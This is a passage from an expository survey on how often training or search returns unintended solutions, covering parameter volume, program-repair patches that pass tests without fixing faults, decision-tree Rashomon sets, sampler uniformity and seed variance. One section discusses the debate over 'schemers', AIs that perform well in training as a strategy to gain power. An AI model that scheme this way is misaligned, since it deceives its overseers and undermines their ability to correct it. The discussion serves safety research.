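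For much of the run, however, the poisoned classifier had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal classifier's only after about 30,000 steps, when it also became much worse at classifying new images. The researchers suggest that poisoning at first simply slowed learning. Pythia's volume also shrank as it learned. A smaller volume can therefore mean that a network has learned more or that it has overfitted, which means it fits its training examples in a way that fails on new ones. Scherlis and Belrose therefore compare networks that have all reached a low training loss.

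These results agree with the volume hypothesis but do not test its central claim, which is about how often training ends in each region. The paper suggests estimating the volume of initial settings from which training leads to a given behaviour. That volume corresponds almost exactly to the probability that training produces the behaviour.

### The local learning coefficient

Another measure of the space around a network is the **local learning coefficient**, which comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of models in which many parameter settings can give the same behaviour. It describes how quickly the volume shrinks as the permitted loss gets closer to the minimum. If V(c) is the volume of nearby settings with a loss within c of the minimum, then for small c

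V(c) ∝ c^λ,

and the exponent λ is the coefficient. Consider a model with two parameters, x and y, and a loss of x² + y². The settings with a loss below c form a disc of area πc, so λ is 1. If the loss is only x², and y can vary over a fixed range without any effect, the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √c, so λ is 1/2. When the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ equals half the number of parameters. Directions that do not affect the loss reduce it, so a lower coefficient indicates a simpler model.

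The coefficient describes how fast the volume shrinks, whereas Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself. If the loss in the example is changed to 100x² + 100y², the disc has a hundredth of the area, but λ is still 1. Under the volume hypothesis, the larger disc is a hundred times as likely. Scherlis and Belrose's method also works at a chosen cutoff, rather than in the limit as the cutoff goes to zero, and needs far fewer samples than the usual way of estimating the coefficient.

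At small cutoffs, Scherlis and Belrose found that volume scales as the cutoff raised to half the number of parameters, whereas studies of the learning coefficient find lower exponents. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the results differ because they measure KL divergence instead of training loss, or because their Gaussian prior limits the volume along directions that have no effect.

### Counting possible schemers

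A dispute in AI alignment also depends on how to weight solutions. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether training could produce a "schemer", an AI that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power. Such an AI would have to understand that it is being trained and have a goal that extends beyond the period for which training rewards it. It would also have to judge that earning reward now will help it, or other AIs, gain the power to achieve that goal.

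Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote Carlsmith's "counting argument" for expecting schemers. An AI that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because earning reward is a means to all of them. There are therefore "more" schemers that do well in training, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to select one. Carlsmith prefers a looser, "hazy" version. There seem to be many ways for training to end in a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think that training avoids them. He admits that this is "not especially principled".

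Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10 to the power of 430 million functions give the right answer to all 992 problems. Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to most other problems, yet the trained network generalised to new ones. An inability to represent the bad functions cannot explain this, since researchers have deliberately trained networks that classify their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data.

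They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. The answer then depends on how the possibilities are divided. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are random, 1/2 if the chord crosses a random radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the disc. The alarm example has the same problem, since the silent function has a probability of 12.5% if functions have equal weight and 91.5% if settings do.

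Several people replied to Belrose and Pope that a count should cover programs or parameter settings instead of functions. If programs are 100 bits long and a general rule takes 20 bits, 2⁸⁰ programs implement the rule and ignore their remaining bits. If storing the training answers takes 60 bits, only 2⁴⁰ programs can do that, even when the remaining bits are free to produce any output on new inputs. Counting programs therefore favours the general rule, which matches experience with neural networks, so the addition example does not refute this kind of count.

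The corrected count does not by itself favour schemers. Suppose that specifying the intended goal takes 50 bits. A schemer can have almost any goal, so specifying its goal takes hardly any bits, but it also needs machinery for working out when to behave well. If that machinery takes 30 bits, schemers outnumber programs with the intended goal by 2²⁰, or about a million to one. If it takes 80 bits, programs with the intended goal outnumber schemers by 2³⁰, or about a billion to one. Neither Belrose and Pope nor those who replied to them give measured values for a real network.

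One reply is that this machinery should not count against schemers if the AI is assumed to be powerful, because any such AI can already plan and deceive. The reply includes the concession that deception also takes extra computation, since the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. A search that favours fast programs would therefore be less likely to return a schemer.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI's goal is a separate part that could be set to anything without changing the rest. They regard goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour, and argue that a network able to pursue any goal would have to store a lot of information that is useless for its actual task. In his report, Carlsmith also considers it quite likely that goals and abilities will be mixed in a "messy" way. If they are, a list of possible goals is a poor guide to what training will produce.

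They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". The addition example does not support such a low figure, because it shows only that giving every function equal weight is wrong. The figure depends more on their claim that training actively disfavours schemers, for which they give brief reasons. One is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed.

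In his reply, Carlsmith agrees that evidence of such a bias would matter more than any count, but does not think that success at generalising is such evidence. An overfitted network follows no consistent rule outside its training data, whereas a schemer pursues the same goal before and after training. A preference for simple rules could therefore rule out overfitting and still allow scheming. He compares the hazy argument to guessing where Bob ate in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Chinese is a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes, even if a similar guess about his other outings was wrong.

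The dispute therefore depends on how much weight training gives to schemers compared with other AIs that earn high reward. Giving each goal equal weight favours schemers, but nobody has shown that training works this way. Weighting by parameter volume has better support, but it would favour schemers only if they occupy more of the parameter space. The May 2026 post treats counting as weak evidence that should count for less the further it is from how AI systems are actually trained. Its comparison is that most possible genomes for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce no legs, yet evolution produced legs easily.

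Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help to detect scheming. Comparing the volumes of schemers and non-schemers would require a trained network of each kind as an anchor, and would measure only the volume around those two networks, not the total for each class. It would also leave out the path that training takes. *Scheming AIs* discusses one route in which gradient descent turns a non-schemer into a schemer because scheming earns more reward. Carlsmith considers it a serious objection that each tiny change along the way would have to increase the reward, but he does not rule the route out.

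## Exhaustive counts in small search spaces

Some search spaces are small enough for a computer to list every solution, so researchers can count the unintended ones instead of arguing about how likely they should be. Automatic program repair is a clear example, because people can judge whether each edit that passes the tests fixes the fault.

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied two of these systems, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real defects in eight open-source programs. They call a patch **plausible** if the patched program passes every test, and **correct** if it also removes the defect without adding new ones. A plausible but incorrect patch is therefore an unintended solution.

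Both tools build their patches from a fixed set of edits. They rank the program's statements by how likely each is to contain the fault, then try edits such as replacing a variable or making a statement run only under some condition. In the standard version, a new condition compares a value in the program with a constant it equalled during a failing test. Such a patch can easily pass the tests without fixing the fault. Suppose a program crashes on any list with more than five entries, and the only failing test uses a list of seven. A patch that skips the crashing statement when the length is exactly seven will pass, but lists of six or eight will still crash the program.

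### Plausible and correct patches

For 45 of the 69 defects, none of the search spaces contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, no search space contained more than one correct patch, and the most for any defect was four. Plausible patches were far more common. The table gives the numbers Prophet found for those 24 defects with its standard settings.

| Program | Tests | Plausible patches | Of which correct | Share correct |
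|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 8,471 | 285 | 18 | 6.3% |
| Six other programs | 12 to 773 each | 2,564 | 7 | 0.3% |

Long and Rinard checked the complete search spaces for correct patches, but counted only the plausible patches that the tool reached in 12 hours. The table also leaves out the 45 defects for which they found no correct patch. Any plausible patch for these defects would be incorrect, so including them could only lower the shares.

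Long and Rinard attribute the difference between PHP and the other programs to PHP's much larger set of tests. For three PHP defects, every plausible patch was correct. The programs also differ in other ways, so GenProg, the evolutionary tool that "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, provides better evidence. Long and Rinard cite an earlier study in which only 5 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were correct, and most of the 110 amounted to deleting functionality. Adding at most two tests per defect eliminated every patch except the five correct ones.

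### The effect of a larger search space

If a search space contains no correct patch, an obvious remedy is to enlarge it. Long and Rinard let the tools edit up to 2,000 statements instead of 200 and allowed more kinds of edit. They recorded whether the first plausible patch for each defect was correct.

| Number of defects | SPR, standard | SPR, largest | Prophet, standard | Prophet, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
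| Correct patch exists in the space | 19 | 24 | 19 | 24 |
| First plausible patch is correct | 11 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| First plausible patch is incorrect | 7 | 9 | 4 | 11 |
| No plausible patch in 12 hours | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The last three rows cover only defects with a correct patch in the space. The largest space has correct patches for five more defects, yet both tools returned fewer correct patches when searching it. One reason is that testing so many candidates takes a long time. The other is that more incorrect patches pass the tests, and a tool may find one of these first.

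One of the intermediate settings separates the two causes. Long and Rinard kept the limit at 200 statements but allowed more kinds of condition, such as "less than". The extra conditions did not add a correct patch for any further defect, and Prophet still found a plausible patch for all 19 defects within 12 hours. But it found 11,415 plausible patches, up from 2,849, and the first plausible patch was correct for 11 defects, down from 15.

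### Every decision tree close to the best

A trained model's performance is a matter of degree, so researchers who want to list the good models have to choose a cutoff. A **Rashomon set** contains every model of a given type whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) produced complete lists of these sets for decision trees in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*. A decision tree classifies examples through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path ends in a "leaf" that gives the answer.

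A tree's score is the share of training examples it gets wrong plus a penalty λ for each leaf, so lower is better. A tree t belongs to the set if

score(t) ≤ (1 + ε) × score of the best tree,

where ε is the margin. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree has five leaves and an error of 20%, which gives a score of 0.25. With a margin of 10%, the limit is 0.275. A tree with four leaves can then have an error of up to 23.5%, while one with seven leaves can have at most 20.5%.

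With only ten yes-or-no features and trees at most four questions deep, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees. Xin and colleagues' program, TreeFARMS, avoids building most of them. It first finds the best score and sets the limit. It then builds trees piece by piece, and for each unfinished tree it calculates the best score any completion could reach, assuming the unfinished parts make no avoidable errors. (Some errors are unavoidable because two examples can have identical features but different labels.) If this score is over the limit, the program discards the unfinished tree and all its completions. The final list is still complete because no discarded tree could have qualified.

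For Monk2, a dataset of 169 examples, about 10⁸ trees are within 10% of the best. For COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, a 15% margin and a smaller penalty per leaf give 10¹² trees. That is too many to store, but the researchers can still sample from them uniformly.

Ordinary training methods find very few of these trees. TreeFARMS took about 46 seconds to list the 10⁸ trees for Monk2. In the same time, a method that samples trees at random according to how well they fit the data found 488 distinct trees, and other methods found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these methods were not within the margin. Two trees that apply the same tests in a different order may classify every example alike, so the number of distinct behaviours could be much smaller than the number of trees.

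With a complete list of good models, researchers can score each one on a second measure. In one of Xin and colleagues' examples, the best-scoring tree was a single leaf that predicted the same class for everyone. When they instead averaged the error rates of the two classes, a tree with six leaves scored best. They also prove how wide the original margin must be for the list to include every tree that does well on this second measure.

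A complete list of good models also supports claims about all of them. In survey data on whether drivers would accept a coupon for a bar, the most important features in every good tree were those about how often the driver went to bars. In the COMPAS data, features about previous offences were very important in some good trees, which is a weaker finding.

Another of their theorems covers changes to the training data. If the best score is 0.25 and someone removes 1% of the examples, the best tree for the remaining data is guaranteed to be in the original set as long as the margin was at least 8%.

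### Sampling with parity constraints

When there are too many solutions to list, researchers can list a small random portion of them. They encode each candidate as a string of bits and use a SAT solver, a program that finds bit values that satisfy a set of logical rules. To select the portion, they add random **parity constraints** to the rules. Each constraint requires the number of ones in a randomly chosen group of bits to be even or odd, as decided by a coin flip.

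If the solutions are 0011, 0101, 1110 and 1000, and the constraint is that the first and third bits must contain an even number of ones, then 0101 and 1110 remain. Any solution has a one-in-two chance of satisfying a random constraint, so each constraint halves the set on average. If 1,024 programs meet a specification, seven constraints leave about eight. The solver lists the remaining programs, ruling out each one it finds before looking for the next, and the computer picks one at random. If none remain, it tries again with new constraints.

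*Sampling for Bayesian Program Learning* (Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum, 2016) uses this method to sample computer programs and proves a limit on how uneven the sampling can be. With eight expected survivors, at least 87.5% of attempts return a solution, and each solution's chance of selection is at least 89% of what it would be under even sampling. Fewer constraints improve the guarantee but leave more survivors to list.

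Ellis and colleagues wanted each extra bit of program length to halve a program's probability, rather than to sample all programs evenly. They chose this weighting in advance, unlike the P(f) of a neural network. Their method gives short programs extra copies and samples evenly from the copies. With a cap of ten bits, a six-bit program gets 16 copies and an eight-bit program gets four. A twelve-bit program gets one copy, as a ten-bit program does, but the sampler keeps it only a quarter of the time. Without a cap, the number of copies would be enormous, because some programs in their text-editing problems were only tens of bits long and others were over 100. A version without the cap produced no samples for any of those problems in under an hour.

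The method was tested on 22 problems. Nineteen involved editing text, and three involved sorting, reversing or counting lists. In one example, the user shows that "1/21/2001" should become "01". One sampled program takes the last two characters, another takes everything from the last 0 onwards, and a third always outputs "01". All three meet the specification but give different results for "1/21/2015".

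For one counting problem, only 80 programs fitted the examples, so Ellis and colleagues could list them all and calculate the exact probability of each. The sampled frequencies were close to these probabilities. Sampling took from at most a second per sample for counting to about 26 minutes for sorting with the largest set of examples. The method also works only when the number of programs that fit the examples is fairly small, and in the experiments it was at most 10⁷.

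### Checking whether a sampler is uniform

If a sampler favours some solutions, it will give a wrong estimate of how many are unintended. Checking for this directly means comparing how often each solution appears, which requires a sample at least five times as large as the number of solutions. JHipster, a configurable web-development tool, has 26,256 valid configurations, so the check would need over 131,000 samples. Many other problems have more than 2⁶⁴ solutions, which is too many to check this way.

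Chakraborty and Meel (2019), in *On Testing of Uniform Samplers*, reduced this cost by examining two solutions at a time. Their test, called Barbarik, works as follows:

1. Draw one solution from the sampler under test and another from a sampler believed to be uniform.
2. Write a new formula whose solutions are all extended versions of one of these two, with equal numbers of each.
3. Run the sampler under test on the new formula many times, and reject it if one of the two appears much more often than the other.

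A biased sampler tends to supply a solution that it produces too often, while the uniform sampler will often supply one that the biased sampler produces too rarely. The number of samples needed does not depend on how many solutions the original formula has. However, the guarantee that Barbarik will reject a biased sampler assumes that the sampler has the same bias between the two solutions in the new formula as in the original.

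Chakraborty and Meel tested three samplers on 101 formulas, some with about 2⁹⁰ solutions. Barbarik rejected QuickSampler and SearchTreeSampler on every formula after only 250 samples. It accepted UniGen2, which uses random constraints of the kind described above, on every formula. Acceptance is a fairly weak result because the settings allowed a sampler to return some solutions four times as often as others.

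The trusted sampler in this experiment was SPUR, which has a mathematical guarantee of uniformity. In *Testing Uniform Random Samplers*, Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues (2025) applied five statistical tests to seven samplers without relying on a trusted one. One test checks whether each bit is a one as often as it should be. Another counts how often the same solution comes up twice. For example, about 725 uniform samples of JHipster's configurations should contain ten matching pairs. The table shows their results for formulas drawn mostly from real software and hardware, with sample sizes chosen to give about ten repeats.

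| Sampler | Tests passed (of 5) | Average number of repeats |
|---|---|---|
| UniGen3 | 5 | 10 |
| KUS | 2 | 9 |
| Smarch | 1 | 11 |
| SearchTreeSampler | 1 | 16 |
| SPUR | 1 | 34 |
| QuickSampler | 0 | 488 |
| CMSGen | 0 | 77,232 |

SPUR's failure casts some doubt on Barbarik's verdicts. A mistake in the code can invalidate an algorithm's mathematical guarantee. Even so, Zeyen and colleagues' tests, which did not use SPUR, also found QuickSampler and SearchTreeSampler to be non-uniform.

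CMSGen's developers had adjusted the settings of an ordinary SAT solver until it did well on Barbarik, but it failed all five of the other tests. KUS passed nearly every test on small artificial formulas but failed three on the more realistic ones. UniGen3 passed every test, but this result needs some caution because Zeyen and colleagues used only formulas that it could sample within ten minutes and a memory limit. A sampler that passes all the tests may still have a bias that they cannot detect.

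### From a count to what a search returns

A count treats all solutions alike, but a search may be much more likely to find some than others, as the turtle-enclosure example showed. A SAT solver only has to find one solution, and Ellis and colleagues note that it may list solutions in any order. CMSGen's many repeats show how strong this bias can be, even after its developers tried to remove it.

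Prophet learns from patches written by human developers and tests the most promising candidates first. Long and Rinard considered a developer who reviews up to ten plausible patches for each defect. Outside PHP, the developer would find correct patches for five defects by reviewing patches in Prophet's order, compared with an expected 2.1 in random order. For PHP, where fewer incorrect patches pass the tests, the figures are 11 and 10.4. The proportion of correct patches in the search space would therefore be a poor guide to how often Prophet returns one.

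Counting also becomes impractical as the space grows. UniGen3's extra constraints grow with the square of the number of variables, and a formula for configuring the Linux kernel has more than 6,000 variables. When a language model repairs programs, counting is difficult because the model can rewrite any part of a program in any way, whereas SPR and Prophet choose from a fixed set of edits. Researchers can sample and check the model's patches, but they have no complete list from which to count the correct ones.

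## Repeated runs: what training and language models return

When a search space is too large to list, researchers can run the search many times and record what comes back. Every run uses the same specification, data and settings but a different random seed. When they train a neural network, the seed usually determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. When a language model writes an answer, the seed determines which of the likely tokens comes next. The researchers set aside runs that fail the specification, sort the rest into classes and use each class's share to estimate the solution distribution.

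The estimate covers only what varied between the runs. For instance, if every run starts from the same partly trained network, the estimate doesn't include how much that network could have varied.

### A million trained networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent samples almost evenly from the parameter settings that fit the training data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) by training the same network up to a million times. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the usual form of gradient descent and calculates each step from a small batch of examples.

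In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned from 10,000 images to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Each run started from new random weights and stopped as soon as the network classified every training image correctly. The researchers then recorded its answers for 100 new images. They counted two networks as computing the same function if all 100 answers matched, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible functions.

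They compared two probabilities for each function f, given the training set S. P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that training returns f, and it can be estimated by counting. If 20,000 of a million trained networks give the same 100 answers, the estimate for that function is 2%. P_B(f|S), the Bayesian posterior, is the probability of getting f by drawing parameters at random and keeping only those that fit the training set. For the silent alarm, P_B(f|S) was 91.5%.

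Drawing random parameters until a network fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues instead drew a million functions from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly describes random networks with infinitely wide layers.

| | Trained networks | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average error on the 100 new images | 1.88% | 1.61% |
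| Share of samples giving one of the 913 functions found by both methods | 97.70% | 99.96% |

The same few dozen functions made up 90% of the results with either method. Each function's probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. More than half of all possible functions get between 47 and 53 of the 100 images wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong. A typical trained network got about two wrong. Random sampling shows the same strong preference for accurate functions, so Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the preference exists before training begins, which supports the volume hypothesis.

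They found similar agreement for other optimisers and for networks that classified film reviews, photographs of clothing or a small set of radar measurements. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per setting. The agreement was looser when calculating P_B required a further approximation.

The details of training still affect the error. With the Adam optimiser, the average error was 1.13% when each step used a batch of 32 training examples and 2.67% when each step used 512. P_B does not depend on batch size, so it cannot explain this difference.

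All the tasks had yes-or-no answers and at most 100 test inputs. Doubling the number of inputs roughly squares the number of runs needed, so a function that appears once in 50 runs on 100 images might appear only once in 2,500 runs on 200. Mingard and colleagues could not measure P_SGD for functions with many errors, because training almost never returned them. The Gaussian process adds some uncertainty because it describes infinitely wide networks rather than real, finite ones.

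Random sampling is also a less reliable guide to training when the training data do not favour a small group of functions. The researchers gave 20% of the training images random labels and tested the networks on 50 new images. The functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks'. The trained networks had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process.

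A similar pattern appears in evolution. RNA molecules fold into shapes, and far more sequences produce some shapes than others. Mingard and colleagues cite research suggesting that evolution reaches each shape roughly as often as random sequences produce it, and that RNA in nature fits this prediction. They say the parallel with neural networks needs further study.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

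The test images in these experiments came from the same source as the training images. Runs that perform similarly on such images can behave very differently on other inputs.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier added on top.

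Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentence pairs from the same source as the training data. On pairs in which matching words are misleading, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would score 50%. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both contain the same words. Some copies had apparently learned to classify a sentence as implied whenever its words appear in the first one. Even the best copy was only moderately better than guessing, so none of the 100 runs had reliably learned to distinguish implication from matching words.

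The copies agreed much more on the ordinary test. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of its examples. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on 526. McCoy and colleagues think some of the 526 are mislabelled, but others require counting or knowledge of the world, such as how long a forearm is.

The copies that handled word order better also seem to occupy a different part of the parameter space. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later research grouped the 100 models by their accuracy on misleading pairs and, separately, by the low-loss region in which they ended up, and the two groupings were essentially the same.

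Small differences between runs can be due to chance, because any test contains a limited number of examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a standard task called MRPC. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation between runs of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the whole population from which the test examples came. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all the variation reflected real differences in performance between runs. The 15% of the smaller model's runs that did best on one set of examples beat the average by only 0.09 points on another set.

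Test-set noise of this size cannot explain a range of 0% to 66.2%. It matters more for some of the smaller differences D'Amour and colleagues measured when they retrained image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising objects, from different seeds.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (ImageNet) | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
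| Heavily pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its accuracy on pixelated ones. On average, two networks gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the objects in unusual settings. The researchers also tested whether chance could explain the spread in accuracy among the networks. If errors fell randomly among them, the probability of a spread as large as the observed one would be 0.002 for the objects in unusual settings and 0.203 for the ordinary photographs, so chance is a reasonable explanation for the spread on ordinary photographs.

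Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Ten networks for diagnosing skin conditions varied in their accuracy on different skin types. The variation appeared systematic for one skin type, but chance could explain most of it for another with a similarly large spread.

D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained BERT from five different seeds and trained each version further in 20 separate runs, producing 100 models. On one task, deciding which person a pronoun referred to, the models' accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees. The correlation between their gender associations for various professions and the real proportion of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

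Retraining with new seeds explores only some of the models that perform equally well, so D'Amour and colleagues describe it as a conservative test. Widely varying results across seeds show that the ordinary test does not determine some important part of the models' behaviour, but similar results do not rule out other solutions.

### Runs that split into two groups

An average over many runs can be a score that no run produced. If half the runs score 0% and half score 60%, the average is 30%. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found this kind of split in small transformers that learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits. When they tested hundreds of seeds on 40-digit numbers, the runs often fell into a successful group and an unsuccessful one.

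As network size increased, the share of successful runs grew fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network of each size might see either a sudden breakthrough or steady progress, depending on the seeds. Single-layer networks added numbers of the training lengths perfectly but never learned to add longer ones.

Training many large language models from scratch would be very expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from an existing one, Qwen2.5. They replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random ones, then trained it again on different mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

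With 5% multiple-choice questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to 0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, one group scored near 0% while another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored in that range with 10%.

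Accuracy can make a gradual improvement look sudden, because an answer that is nearly right still counts as wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the probability the models gave to the right answers. The results for the 10% mixture still formed two groups (p < 0.001). However, all the copies shared most of their original weights, so the experiment does not show how much complete training runs would vary.

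*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random initialisations. Some abilities appeared suddenly and at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned an attention pattern that the task depended on. An attention pattern is a particular way of using information from other parts of the text.

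### Random changes to a finished model

Changing the weights of a trained model at random takes far less computation than training it again. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola added a small random number to every weight of a pretrained language model, measured the altered model's performance, and repeated this many times. They chose a typical size for the changes, whereas Scherlis and Belrose had measured how far a network's weights can move before its behaviour changes.

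They define solution density as the probability that a random change raises the score by at least a chosen margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Here θ is the original set of weights, ε is the random change and s is the score on a task. The density increased with size in the Qwen2.5 models. Few random changes improved the smallest models, but many improved the larger ones.

Gan and Isola tested 500 altered versions on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry to see whether the same changes helped with all of them. They ranked the versions on each task and calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings. Their measure of diversity is 1 minus the average correlation, so it is 0 if the versions rank the same on every task and 1 if the rankings are, on average, uncorrelated. Diversity also rose with model size. Versions that improved most on one task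 often became worse at others, so keeping the version with the best score on a single task could mean losing abilities that the task did not test.

Some of the improvement came only from the format of the answers. For school mathematics problems, the researchers made 3,000 altered versions of a three-billion-parameter model, kept the best 50 and took a majority vote on the answer to each problem. The vote was correct for 86.7% of the problems. For 19.0% of the problems, the original model had the right answer but in a format the scoring program rejected. For another 12.3%, the original answer was wrong and the vote corrected it.

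Experiments with much smaller networks suggest that this diversity comes from varied pretraining. When a network had been trained to continue many kinds of curve, its neighbours continued a straight line in many different ways, whereas nearly all the neighbours of a network trained only on straight lines continued it correctly. None of these altered networks came from training, so the results show which solutions lie near a trained model but not how often training would return them.

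### Repeated answers to open-ended requests

Repeated runs are much easier with language models, because anyone can send the same request many times. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as requests for slogans, product descriptions and metaphors. They report detailed results for 25 models.

The similarity score compares the embeddings of two responses, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. A score of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. For 79% of the combinations of request and model, the average score over all pairs of responses was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also alike, with average scores of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same slogan, word for word, for a page about success and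 wealth.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues compare them with the scores of randomly paired responses, which are between 0.1 and 0.2, but such pairs usually concern different subjects. Two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format, even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs answering the same request with clearly different ideas still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, which would show whether people's answers are less alike.

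The two groups also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues originally said the responses formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In their current version, they refer more cautiously to two prominent regions in a two-dimensional plot. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new responses from 15 models and had a language model label each comparison. The river appeared in 80.5% of the responses and the weaver in 13.6%. In the responses that Jiang and colleagues supplied, which came from 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

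The measured diversity depends on how the responses are counted. Some responses listed several metaphors instead of giving one. With these included, the exponential of the entropy was 6.23, equivalent to about six equally common metaphors. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, it was 1.86. Grouping the same 750 responses by their embeddings gave even higher numbers, with one method finding at least 22 clusters for every topic. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

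Both groups agree that one metaphor dominates, but they differ on the remedy. Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of response pairs still scored above 0.8 with a sampling method intended to increase variety, and they argue that developers should also address the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request reliably increased the measured diversity, which suggests that the models can produce other answers but rarely do so by default.

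### When every program makes the same mistake

A language model can misunderstand a programming request in the same way every time. Several tools for clarifying requests rely on the model's interpretation varying when a request is unclear. They generate several programs with the model, run them on the same inputs, and ask the user a question if the outputs differ. If the outputs match, they treat the request as clear.

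Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this assumption. In one of their examples, the task is to find the maximum value in a list that may contain whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's tests accept only the largest whole number. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and 5, its programs would return 7.5 instead of 5.

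**Semantic collapse** occurs when all the sampled programs give the same outputs on the test inputs. Richter and Papadakis call it detrimental if the shared behaviour is wrong. They measured it with ambiguous versions of the 378 short Python tasks in the MBPP benchmark. The table shows how often all the programs for a task behaved alike, and the average chance that at least one was correct.

| Programs per task | Claude Sonnet 4.5: all alike | At least one correct | GPT-4.1-mini: all alike | At least one correct | Qwen3 32B: all alike | At least one correct |
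|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 44.0% | 100% | 36.4% | 100% | 39.0% |
| 5 | 86.5% | 49.1% | 79.4% | 43.5% | 85.7% | 48.6% |
| 10 | 59.8% | 50.7% | 50.3% | 45.8% | 73.0% | 51.2% |
| 25 | 52.6% | 52.1% | 43.9% | 48.4% | 23.8% | 54.8% |

The first row is 100% for every model because a single program has nothing to be compared with. More samples revealed more differences, but even with 25 programs per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs all agreed on over half of the ambiguous tasks. Extra samples also did little to make up for the unclear descriptions. Going from one program to 25 raised that model's chance of a correct answer from 44.0% to 52.1%, compared with 85.2% for 25 programs written from the original descriptions.

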